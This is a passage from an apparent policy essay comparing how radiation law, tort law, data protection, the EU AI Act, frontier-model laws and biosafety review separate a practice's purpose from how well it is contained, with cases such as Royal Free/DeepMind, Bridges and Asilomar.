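For machines that scan people for non-medical reasons, mostly in prisons and at ports, the Regulations require more than weighing benefit against harm. The operator must either justify each exposure or review the practice regularly, and must work to dose constraints significantly below the ordinary limits. The operator must also explain the scan to the person and get their consent beforehand. So even a very small dose does not by itself make such a scan acceptable. But the consent rule exempts police forces and prisons, so it does not protect the people least able to refuse.

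### Radioactive toys

The ban on radioactive toys is the clearest case of a regulator rejecting a purpose despite excellent protection. Suppose a manufacturer wants to make a doll with eyes that glow in the dark, and seals a little tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, inside strong glass tubes. A child who plays with the doll receives 0.001 mSv a year, which is a thousandth of the public limit and about as much as the average person in Britain gets from all sources in three and a half hours.

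The doll is still illegal under the 2004 Regulations, which say that nobody may knowingly or recklessly add any radioactive substance to a toy or personal ornament during production, or import or export one that contains it. The ban on added substances has no minimum dose, so the manufacturer cannot avoid it by using better glass.

The UK government lists tritium lighting in watches, safety signs and instruments among the existing practices, and applies the ornament ban to articles in which the radioactivity is only decorative. The same tritium tube could therefore be lawful in a watch, where it helps someone tell the time at night, but unlawful in a pendant.

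It is less obvious that the ban is right. If 100,000 children own the doll, their doses add up to 0.1 sievert a year. Radiation protection normally assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, and a common round figure is a 5% chance of a fatal cancer per sievert. That gives 0.005 expected deaths a year, or one every 200 years, though the figure would be somewhat higher for children, who are more sensitive to radiation. If society would pay £2 million to prevent a death, the harm is worth £10,000 a year, or 10p per doll. Plenty of parents would pay more than 10p for glowing eyes, so a regulator weighing harms and benefits case by case might well approve the doll.

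The ban on tritium in toys has other plausible explanations. Ordinary luminous paint also glows, so the tritium adds very little. Children cannot consent to the risk, and a flat ban saves officials from assessing thousands of trivial products. Some of the worry is about containment, because toys break and small children swallow the pieces. The ban is therefore strong evidence that lawmakers do not accept a low dose as a sufficient defence, but weaker evidence that they object to the purpose alone.

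The rule is less strict for activation, which means making a material radioactive by irradiating it. Activating a toy's materials is unlawful only if it increases their radioactivity by an amount that "cannot be disregarded from a radiation protection point of view", so the size of the increase decides whether the activation is lawful.

### When better protection justifies the practice

Michel Bourguignon, a professor of medical physics and a senior official at the French nuclear safety authority, argues in *Justification and optimisation in radiation protection* that many practices are justified only because someone has already optimised them. He therefore doubts that officials can judge a practice first and improve its protections later, as the order of the three principles suggests.

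His best example is radioscopy, in which a doctor watches a live X-ray image of the patient. During the First World War, surgeons used simple fluorescent screens to find shrapnel in wounded soldiers, and doctors later used them to look for tuberculosis. The radiologist stood behind the screen, in line with the beam, and many radiologists developed leukaemia. In the 1950s, image intensifiers let doctors do the same work with better protection. European law prohibited radioscopy without them in 1996. The purpose had not changed, but the old technique was no longer justified once a safer one could replace it.

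Bourguignon makes a similar point about heart scans. A CT scan of the coronary arteries can spare the patient an invasive procedure, but it needs a high radiation dose to show small blockages. If the result is unclear, the patient still has to undergo the invasive procedure and receives both doses. Whether the scan is justified therefore depends on how often it gives a clear result at a tolerable dose, and judging that requires knowing the technical details.

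He is right that the two tests interact, but the test of purpose is still necessary. As with the fraud-scoring model, better protection can make a practice justified only when the benefit exceeds all the other costs and harms. Someone has to estimate that benefit and those other costs and harms, neither of which is a fact about radiation.

Officials who decide early whether to approve a purpose have to assume some level of protection, so they should be willing to reopen the decision if the protection turns out better or worse than expected. The British review procedure allows this.

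### The proposal to let other approvals count

In November 2025, a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton criticised the separate test more directly, in a report to the prime minister on why nuclear projects in Britain cost so much. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) found that justification adds up to two years of work "without any apparent upside". Safety, environmental and planning officials later examine the same issues in more detail. Each application costs the environment department about £750,000 and can cost the developer the same amount. The United States, Canada, France and Japan have no separate process, and treat a design as justified if it meets their licensing and environmental standards. Fingleton thought it implausible that a project with both planning permission and a nuclear site licence could then fail the justification test.

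Under Recommendation 35, the government should propose legislation to make any one of three approvals count as justification for a nuclear installation: planning permission, a nuclear site licence, or completion of Stage 2 of the Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site. The environment secretary should also determine that electricity generation in light water reactors, the most common kind, is justified as a class. If the secretary does not do this in time, Parliament should pass a statute declaring the class justified. Fingleton set a deadline of December 2027.

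The second part is compatible with keeping purpose and protection separate. Fingleton points out that the maker of a new CT scanner has to meet technical standards but does not have to prove that medical imaging is worthwhile. He wants reactors treated the same way, with one decision on purpose for the whole class. That is a sensible way to avoid deciding the same question repeatedly.

The first part is more radical because the three approvals differ in how far they consider purpose. Planning decisions follow national policy statements that address the need for new power stations, so planning permission includes a judgement about purpose. The design assessment and the site licence are mainly about safety, security and the environment. If either could replace justification, a finding that a reactor is well protected would legally count as a finding that it is worth having. Fingleton can reply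 that the government has already decided that the country needs nuclear power, and that the review took that commitment as given. That reply is valid only if someone has made that decision and it still holds.

The UK government responded on 13 March 2026 in *Building our nuclear nation*. It agreed with the intent of Recommendation 35 but said there was "a better way to do this". Great British Energy – Nuclear, a state-owned company that develops new reactors, would apply within six months for a determination covering all light water reactors. Ministers would then simplify the route for other types, and would consider legislation only if this failed. The plan relies on Regulation 12, which lets a minister decide whether a practice is new or existing. Existing practices need no fresh approval, and Britain was running a light water reactor long before 2018. The environment department had nevertheless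 classed Rolls-Royce's light water design as new, because it differed from the large plants already approved and no small modular reactors were operating in Britain.

So the response keeps a separate decision about purpose but would make it once for a much larger class. The existing procedure was still in use in July 2026, when UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) gave the Rolls-Royce approval legal force, two years after the application. According to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* (2026), the government expects to finish the reform programme by the end of 2027, subject to the parliamentary timetable. The regulators are also speeding up the other approvals. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the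 nuclear and environmental regulators told ministers how they would license new designs faster.

### Safety and need in California

The United States may have no separate justification process, but it divides authority over nuclear power. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law did not allow states to do this. The Supreme Court ruled for California in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

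Justice Byron White's opinion for the Court gave the federal government complete control over radiation safety and left the states their traditional control over whether they need a power plant, what kind it should be and what it will cost. A federal licence therefore means that a plant is safe enough to build, but a state can still decide that it doesn't need the plant. California could ban nuclear plants because they might be a bad investment, but not because it thought them unsafe. It argued that reactors with nowhere to send their spent fuel might have to shut down early, leaving customers with the bill.

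There was good reason to doubt that the legislature's real motive was economic. It passed the law as an alternative to a stricter ballot measure that arose largely from safety concerns, and people fear radioactive waste for reasons other than its cost. White accepted the economic explanation anyway. He thought courts are bad at discovering why a legislature voted as it did, since different members have different reasons. He also thought the inquiry would be pointless here, because California could have stopped new plants one at a time by rejecting each on economic grounds.

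Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but rejected the view that states could not ban nuclear plants for safety reasons. In his view, Congress had taken over only the question of how to build and run a plant safely. He reasoned that a state that feared a meltdown could still ban plants, because deciding whether to accept a hazard is different from deciding how to control it.

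Blackmun's distinction is closer to the one between containment and legitimacy, since people can reasonably refuse a risk that experts have reduced as far as they can. White's distinction is between safety and economics. If the law allows objections to cost but not to danger, people who fear danger will talk about cost. Similarly, if regulators accepted only evidence about leaks and misuse of AI, critics who objected to a system's purpose could have to present their case as a worry about security.

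### Liability for dangerous activities

The common law mostly deals with dangerous activities after they have caused harm. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire. Water from the reservoir burst through disused mine shafts below and flooded a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless. Under the ruling, someone who brings a dangerous thing onto their land for an unusual use is liable for the damage if it escapes.

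In England, the *Rylands* rule applies only when containment fails. In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded inside a munitions factory and injured an inspector. She lost under the rule because nothing had escaped from the premises.

American law puts less weight on escape. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, summarises the case law in its *Restatements*. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), someone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the resulting harm even after taking the utmost care to prevent it. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

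- how high the risk is
- how severe the harm is likely to be
- whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether the place is suitable
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

If a court applied strict liability to running a very dangerous AI model, the developer could not defend itself by proving that its security was excellent. It would have to pay for any harm the model caused, but it could keep running the model as long as it could pay. Strict liability therefore gives only limited support to the view that some activities should not happen even when they are well contained.

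The last factor can also work in the operator's favour. According to the *Restatement*'s commentary, courts in Texas and Oklahoma did not treat a properly run rural oil well as abnormally dangerous, while courts in Kansas and Indiana did. A neighbour whose land is ruined can therefore have a weaker claim because the local economy depends on oil. The Institute later dropped the factor. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and still creates a highly significant risk when everyone takes reasonable care.

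Both versions leave a large role for containment. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway wanted the chemical's manufacturer held strictly liable for the clean-up, meaning that the railway would not have to prove negligence. Judge Richard Posner refused, reasoning that the chemical had leaked because someone had been careless with the car and that ordinary care would have prevented it. Negligence law is enough where reasonable care can remove the danger.

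## Data protection and AI law: when a secure system is still unlawful

Radiation law gives the decision about purpose to a minister, but data protection law leaves it mostly to the organisation that wants the data. That organisation must then be able to defend its decision before a regulator or a court. The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and covers almost any use of information about identifiable people, including to train AI models. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

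### Lawful basis and security in the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR contains the general principles. An organisation must use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly, for purposes it has specified, and must take no more than those purposes need. It must also keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it when it is no longer necessary. Article 6 lists the only six grounds that make a use lawful:

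- the person has consented
- a contract with the person requires it
- another law requires it
- it protects someone's life
- it is necessary for a task in the public interest
- it serves the organisation's legitimate interests, and the person's own interests do not override them

Health records need a further justification under Article 9.

Article 32 requires organisations to take security measures suited to the risk, such as encryption, reliable backups and regular testing. None of these measures provides a lawful ground for processing under Article 6. If a company obtains medical records without a lawful ground, it breaks the law as soon as it has them, however well it encrypts them. A hospital that has every patient's consent still breaks the law if it leaves the records on an open server.

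The maximum fine for breaking Article 32 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking Article 5 or Article 6 is twice that. This suggests legislators considered unlawful use worse than weak security, but security is also one of the principles in Article 5, so a regulator can punish a serious leak at the higher rate too.

Before starting anything likely to put people's rights at high risk, an organisation must write an impact assessment. Under Article 35(7), it must describe the planned use and its purposes, evaluate whether the use is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures that will reduce those risks, including security. The benefits agency with the fraud-scoring model could describe in detail the protected system that cut the chance of a leak to 0.1%. It would still have to explain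 separately why it needs to score a million people instead of investigating the ones it has some reason to suspect.

This necessity test is narrower than the legitimacy question. The agency has to show that scoring everyone is a reasonable way to find fraud, but not that claimants accept the arrangement or that finding this much fraud is worth the trouble.

Security can also help to make a use lawful. When an organisation wants to reuse data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists safeguards such as encryption among five factors for deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. An organisation that relies on its legitimate interests has to weigh them against the interests of the people whose data it uses, and good protection can decide the outcome in its favour. Under Article 36, an organisation has to consult the regulator in advance only if its assessment shows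 a high risk that it cannot reduce. A well-protected project with a poor purpose may therefore start before any official has reviewed it.

A developer who can work entirely with anonymous or invented records settles the data protection question by technical means, because the GDPR does not apply to data from which nobody can identify anyone.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free, an NHS trust with three London hospitals, agreed to share patient records for a project by DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was building Streams, a phone app that would warn doctors when blood or urine tests showed signs of acute kidney injury. The app used a decision tree that the NHS had already adopted, and no AI. In October the trust sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and opened a live feed of new ones. The records covered about 1.6 million people and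 included admissions, test results and some notes typed by staff.

The security was good, according to Google's evidence in *Prismall v Google UK* (2023), a High Court lawsuit that one of the patients later brought. The records travelled over an encrypted connection on the NHS's network to servers in locked cages at a high-security British data centre. Only a few DeepMind employees could access the records, and DeepMind kept them apart from its other data. But both sides agreed that nobody had told the patients about the transfer, asked for their consent or given them a chance to opt out.

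When the arrangement was criticized in 2016, its defenders talked a lot about security. The privacy group medConfidential, which had complained to the regulator, collected their replies in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, said that Google had "the very best privacy and secure infrastructure" for sensitive data. Hugh Montgomery, a professor who advised the project, told BBC radio that the data was encrypted end to end and met a standard most hospital trusts did not reach. medConfidential chose the quotations to embarrass them, and Montgomery also said that the project had to obey the law. Still, encryption would not have addressed a patient's objection to not being asked.

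The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its findings on 3 July 2017. The GDPR was not yet in force, so the ICO applied the Data Protection Act 1998. It found that the Royal Free had breached four of the Act's eight principles, as the health technology news site Digital Health reported.

The first principle required fair and lawful use. Doctors can normally share records with colleagues who are treating the same patient, because patients expect this and so give implied consent. The trust relied on implied consent, but the ICO did not accept that testing an app was "direct care". A patient arriving at the emergency department would not have expected a company to use their records to test new software.

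The trust also breached the third principle, which forbids processing excessive personal data. In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO wrote that it was not persuaded that handing over 1.6 million records for a test was necessary and proportionate. The trust assessed the effect on privacy only after DeepMind had the data. Patients had a right to object under the sixth principle, but they could not use it because they did not know about the transfer.

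Google disputes how much data the test involved. Its witness said that DeepMind designed the app with invented records, and that clinicians then compared its alerts with their own diagnoses for only 200 to 300 real patients. The other records sat in the system unopened. The judges did not settle the dispute, but Google's figure makes the complaint that the trust supplied too much data look stronger. If 300 records were enough for the test, the trust had supplied more than 5,000 for each one used. Google could reply that Streams looks for changes over time and therefore needs earlier results for whoever comes in. That would be a good reason to hold many records once clinicians were using the app to treat patients, but it is a weaker one during a test confined to patients whom the kidney team was already seeing.

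DeepMind responded the same day. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, admitted that the company had underestimated the rules on patient data and thought too little about patients and the public. They also wrote, "No issues have been raised about the safety or security of the data."

That sentence is hard to reconcile with the fourth breach, because the seventh principle concerned security. It required appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect data, and also governed contracts with outside companies that handle data on an organisation's behalf. Mishcon de Reya's *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017) quotes the ICO's letter to the trust, in which the regulator found that the contract did not go far enough to ensure that DeepMind would process "only the minimal possible data" and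 only for limited purposes. The law firm Mishcon de Reya later acted for the patients, but the legal blog Inside Privacy describes the finding in much the same way.

So the ICO found fault with the contract but, as far as these accounts show, not with the encryption or the data centre. Suleyman and King were right only if "security" means keeping intruders out, rather than everything the seventh principle covered. They concede in their own post that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed" about the project and the rules for handling data.

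This makes the Royal Free a weaker example of good containment than it first appears. A contract that limits what a company may do with data is a form of access control, and this one was loose. According to the Court of Appeal's *Prismall v Google* (2024), the contract entitled Google and DeepMind to use the records for purposes beyond direct patient care, though Google says they never did. A tighter contract would have cured the breach of the seventh principle and might have reduced the number of records, but patients would still not have been told what was happening.

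*ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, calls DeepMind's involvement largely "a red herring", because most of the ICO's criticisms would have applied equally if the hospital had built and tested the app itself. No record would then have left the trust.

The ICO required the trust to find a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit, but it did not impose a fine or stop the project. It was confident that the trust could meet these requirements and carry on. The project's purpose was never seriously in doubt. Nurses said the app saved them up to two hours a day, and the ICO welcomed the positive results of the trial. The Royal Free could have pursued the same purpose lawfully by telling patients and taking fewer records. It could also have tried section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006, which allows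 confidential medical information to be shared without consent in specific circumstances. The Court of Appeal noted that the trust did not use this section.

The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. According to Royal Free London, the auditors found nothing to cast doubt on the safety and security of the data, and by July 2019 the ICO had no outstanding concerns about how Streams was using it. Linklaters also argued that the earlier testing had not breached confidence, because it would not have troubled a reasonable clinician's conscience. Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the health service on confidentiality, rejected this argument (National Data Guardian, 2018). She thought a breach should be judged by what patients reasonably expect. She also doubted that it was proportionate to use so many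 people's records for a system that would help relatively few of them.

The patients' lawsuit failed for a largely unrelated reason. Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of all 1.6 million people, so he had to show that each of them had a realistic claim, including someone whose record held only trivial facts they had already made public. Mrs Justice Heather Williams dismissed the case in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. The appeal judges stressed that they were not deciding whether individual patients had valid claims, and both sides accepted that some of those claims might have succeeded.

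### Facial recognition in South Wales

A separate part of British data protection law covers police work. As a public authority, the police must also comply with the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and a public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and in a proportionate way. The leading case on live facial recognition is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

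South Wales Police had used the cameras about 50 times since May 2017 and may have scanned 500,000 faces. If a face did not match anyone on the watchlist, the software immediately deleted the image and its measurements, before any officer could see them. The force had the same time limits as Norwich for keeping alert images and ordinary CCTV footage. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice in Cardiff, once near a shopping street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition.

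He won on three of his five grounds of appeal. The most important was that the scanning was not in accordance with the law, because individual officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. One category on the watchlist was "persons where intelligence is required", which could have covered anybody of interest to the police. The force's documents set no limits on location and recorded only that it had tried the cameras at all kinds of events. Instant deletion did not limit officers' freedom to make either decision.

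The impact assessment was also defective, because the force had assumed that the scanning did not infringe Article 8. The force had breached its duty to consider equality as well, because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal saw no clear evidence of such bias.

Bridges lost on a technical point about a policy document and, more significantly, on proportionality. English courts consider four things when deciding whether an interference with rights is proportionate: whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure is rationally connected to it, whether something less intrusive would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. Bridges contested only the last of these. The benefits included two arrests on the shopping street. A computer had processed his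 face for a moment and discarded the result, and the judges considered this harm negligible.

On this issue, containment nearly settled the case. If the police had kept images of every face for a year, or let officers browse them, the judges could not have called the effect on Bridges negligible. They described instant deletion as a crucial element of the scheme and hoped future policies would make it compulsory.

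The judges' reasoning about the other people scanned is more doubtful. Bridges's lawyers argued that the court should count the effect on everyone the cameras scanned. The judges replied that he had complained only about his own rights, and that a very small impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected". But they had counted the benefits to the whole community, so it seems lopsided to count the effect on only one man. They accepted that a court might have to consider everyone if somebody challenged a general policy instead of particular deployments. They did not strictly need to decide the point, because they had already found the scanning unlawful. They also did not rule on the Information Commissioner's argument that the processing failed the stricter statutory test of being "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, because that argument fell outside the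 appeal.

The judges declared the deployments unlawful but did not say that the police must never use such cameras. A force could fix the main defect by writing better rules, as London's Metropolitan Police did in the policy that the High Court upheld in April 2026. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the claimants' narrow framing of that challenge left significant questions unanswered. Equality was one of them, because the claimants brought no separate challenge under the equality duty (Local Government Lawyer, *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*).

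Parliament may answer some of these questions instead. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee police use of the technology.

### Banned uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than data protection law, because Article 5 bans some uses of AI outright. Fry's list of banned practices includes social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or CCTV, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school. A company that built such a database would break the ban even if it stored the images offline, where no intelligence service could reach them.

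Most of the exceptions depend on purpose. An employer may use AI to infer whether staff are angry or unhappy only for medical or safety reasons. Police may scan a public place with live facial recognition only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or identifying a suspect in a serious crime. Even then, national law must permit the scan, and a judge or an independent authority must normally approve it first. Retention periods as short as those in Norwich would not satisfy these requirements.

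Reducing harm can still take a system outside some of the bans. For example, the ban on manipulative techniques applies only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, so it may not apply if the developer removes that harm.

The EU AI Act requires safeguards for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, policing and access to public benefits. Under Article 9, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them to an acceptable level. Under Article 15, the system must be accurate, robust and able to resist outsiders who try to alter its behaviour, for instance by corrupting its training data. The provider doesn't also have to show that anyone needs the system. Article 27 requires some users, including public bodies, to assess the system's effect on fundamental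 rights, but this assessment doesn't have to include the GDPR's test of necessity and proportionality.

The benefits agency's model would probably be high-risk. If it scored claimants on behaviour unconnected with their claims, such as social media posts, and treated them worse as a result, it could count as social scoring and become illegal. Moving it to a more secure computer would not change its category.

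The Act's timetable has changed since Fry wrote. The original bans have applied since February 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk duties until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Parliament's version of the ban exempted image generators with effective safeguards against such use. Under that version, containment could keep a general-purpose image generator legal, but an app sold for undressing people in photographs would have no defence.

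### Laws on frontier models

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are harder to regulate by purpose because the same model can write poems, screen job applicants and look for flaws in software. Laws aimed at their developers mostly address the dangers the models pose.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk and how they secure unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Freezing the payments of 20,000 honest claimants at a cost of £10 million would not come close to meeting this definition.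 Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must also publish its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Critics can then dispute those uses, but the law doesn't require anyone to show that they are worth having or that the public wants the model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with their most capable models only if they judge the "systemic" risks acceptable. These risks include help with weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The companies must also specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, but they do not have to show that the model is needed or wanted. A separate copyright chapter requires developers to respect website owners' instructions not to copy their work.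 Securing the finished model well is no defence for a developer that trained it on material it had no right to take.

At the start of December 2026, the US Congress had three major AI proposals before it, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

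- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. The power to block a model depends on its danger, and Transformer describes no duty to prove a need for it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This resembles a reactor's site licence more than the separate justification decision in radiation law, because the developer would have to satisfy officials about danger rather than benefit.
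- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Of all these measures, that limit comes closest to a decision about whether society wants a more capable model yet, but again nobody would have to demonstrate a need.

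There is a reasonable case for leaving purpose out of such laws. An official who tried to judge the overall value of a general-purpose model in advance would mostly be guessing, and other laws can deal with particular uses when they arise. The GDPR applies to a hospital that feeds patient records into a frontier model, and Article 5 of the AI Act applies to an employer that uses the model to infer its workers' emotions.

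This division of labour works less well for objections to the model itself. Someone may think that no company should build a system far more capable than people, or that a handful of executives should not make so large a decision. These objections do not concern any particular use of the model, so a law about uses will not address them, and a law about danger will do so only if the objector can prove the danger. Legislators could decide the question for a whole class of models, as British ministers do for reactors, but none of these laws or bills requires them to. The nonprofits that sued in San Francisco in November 2026 to halt frontier development are relying instead on California's general laws against unfair business practices.

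## Review of biological and medical research: biosafety and ethical approval

Legislators who leave purpose out of laws on frontier AI can argue that nobody knows in advance how people will use a general-purpose technology. Molecular biologists had the same problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. They decided to address containment first and leave other questions for later. Meanwhile, medicine was moving towards ethics boards, which ask whether a study treats its subjects properly. The United States still has both systems, and some of its fiercest disputes over research have been about work that neither fully covers.

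### The Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 the technique had become much easier, and Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could consider the hazards. About 150 scientists attended that conference in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast.

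Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the conclusions. Most of the work could go ahead, provided that the containment matched the estimated risk "as closely as possible". They described four levels:

- For minimal risk, staff wear laboratory coats and do not eat, drink or smoke at work.
- For low risk, only laboratory staff may enter, nobody sucks liquids into a tube by mouth, and work that creates a fine spray takes place in a safety cabinet.
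- For moderate risk, the laboratory keeps its air pressure below that outside, and the microbes must be poor at multiplying elsewhere.
- For high risk, the laboratory has air locks and treats its waste, and everybody showers on the way out.

The conference's most original idea was to use weakened microbes. Berg and colleagues thought that bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They admitted that matching containment to risk would be partly guesswork at first. For example, they wanted stricter containment for mammal DNA than for frog DNA, because mammal DNA seemed more likely to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. Today's biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, grew partly out of their scale of containment, and some AI developers have borrowed the idea for their own safety levels.

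The conference also agreed that scientists should not yet do some experiments at all, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. The stated reason was that existing containment was not good enough, so a better laboratory or a weaker microbe could have made the same experiments acceptable. The conference did not reject any experiment for having a bad aim, which would have been a judgement about legitimacy.

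### What the conference left out

The Asilomar conference did not consider whether anyone should genetically engineer crops, animals or people. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, write that the organisers deliberately left out the ethical and legal questions, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were speculative and "certainly not imminent". They also think events have vindicated the conference. In the following 20 years, scientists carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and regulators relaxed the rules as evidence accumulated.

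A narrower agenda also made agreement possible. The Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) reprints part of an opinion article reporting a consensus that the meeting succeeded only because its organisers had kept to questions of safety. Even with this limit, scientists argued over definitions until the lunch bell on the last day, according to Fredrickson. Berg then called a vote, and only four or five people opposed the statement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules the next day.

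Before the vote, the activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar conference an open letter saying that such decisions "must not be made without public participation". The participants received copies but did not formally discuss it. Senator Edward Kennedy later complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his complaint and argues that scientists reduced the debate to the risks they understood best and then expected everyone else to defer to them. GMWatch (2025) quotes the historian Charles Weiner, who wrote that Asilomar was concerned with "the means, not the ends".

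Berg and Singer's claim that the applications were too remote to discuss is only partly convincing. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method three months before the conference, so somebody there was already thinking about commercial use. The critics' main evidence, the long fight over genetically modified crops, is also weaker than it looks. Jasanoff and colleagues see that fight, with its boycotts and wrecked test plots, as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had excluded, but an extra session in 1975 probably would not have prevented it. The participants were nearly all molecular biologists whom Berg had chosen, and they had no special authority to decide what farmers should grow or what people should eat.

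The narrow agenda was therefore reasonable for deciding how to run a laboratory, but it was a mistake to treat the answer as settling a wider decision. Jasanoff and colleagues point out that American officials later approved modified crops with little further public deliberation, although Asilomar had not considered releasing organisms on purpose. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that when many of the original organisers met again in 2000, the participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, because commercial interests had grown and assurances about containment had not settled the dispute over food.

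Commentators also disagree about whether the conference earned public trust. Berg and Singer believe that it helped scientists avoid restrictive legislation and build a consensus. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, considers the conference's approach to self-regulation more important than its specific rules. Hurlbut concedes that this approach may protect scientists' autonomy in the short run but argues that it has ultimately bred distrust. Both views could be right about different periods.

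About 300 people attended a 50th anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. The recommendations that followed still addressed how to "safely proceed with exciting new areas", in the words of one organiser quoted in Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. But some of these areas do not fit the old approach of containment. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) describes proposals for bacteria that would live in concrete and repair its cracks, so they could not serve their purpose if kept in a laboratory.

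### Biosafety committees and ethics boards

American research institutions divide the approval of experiments between two committees. Under the NIH's guidelines, an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The committee checks the proposed containment level, facilities, procedures and staff training, but its role does not include deciding whether the experiment is worth doing.

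The ethics boards, officially called institutional review boards, have a different origin. For 40 years, US Public Health Service doctors watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, and did not treat them even after penicillin became the standard treatment. Public anger led to the National Research Act, which became law in July 1974, the same month Berg's group published its appeal. A board needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It reviews research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers treat, question or otherwise interact with, or whose identifiable private information they use. A hospital's managers may block a study the board has approved but cannot approve one it has rejected.

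Some projects need both approvals. In a gene therapy trial, the biosafety committee considers whether a modified virus might spread to other people, while the ethics board considers the patients who receive it. The death of Jesse Gelsinger in September 1999 shows why biosafety approval cannot replace ethical approval. Gelsinger, who was 18, joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania and died after a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. The virus had not escaped, but federal investigators found that the researchers had treated him although his blood ammonia was above the trial's own limit, and that the consent form had not mentioned the deaths of monkeys in earlier tests.

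### The criteria for approving research on people

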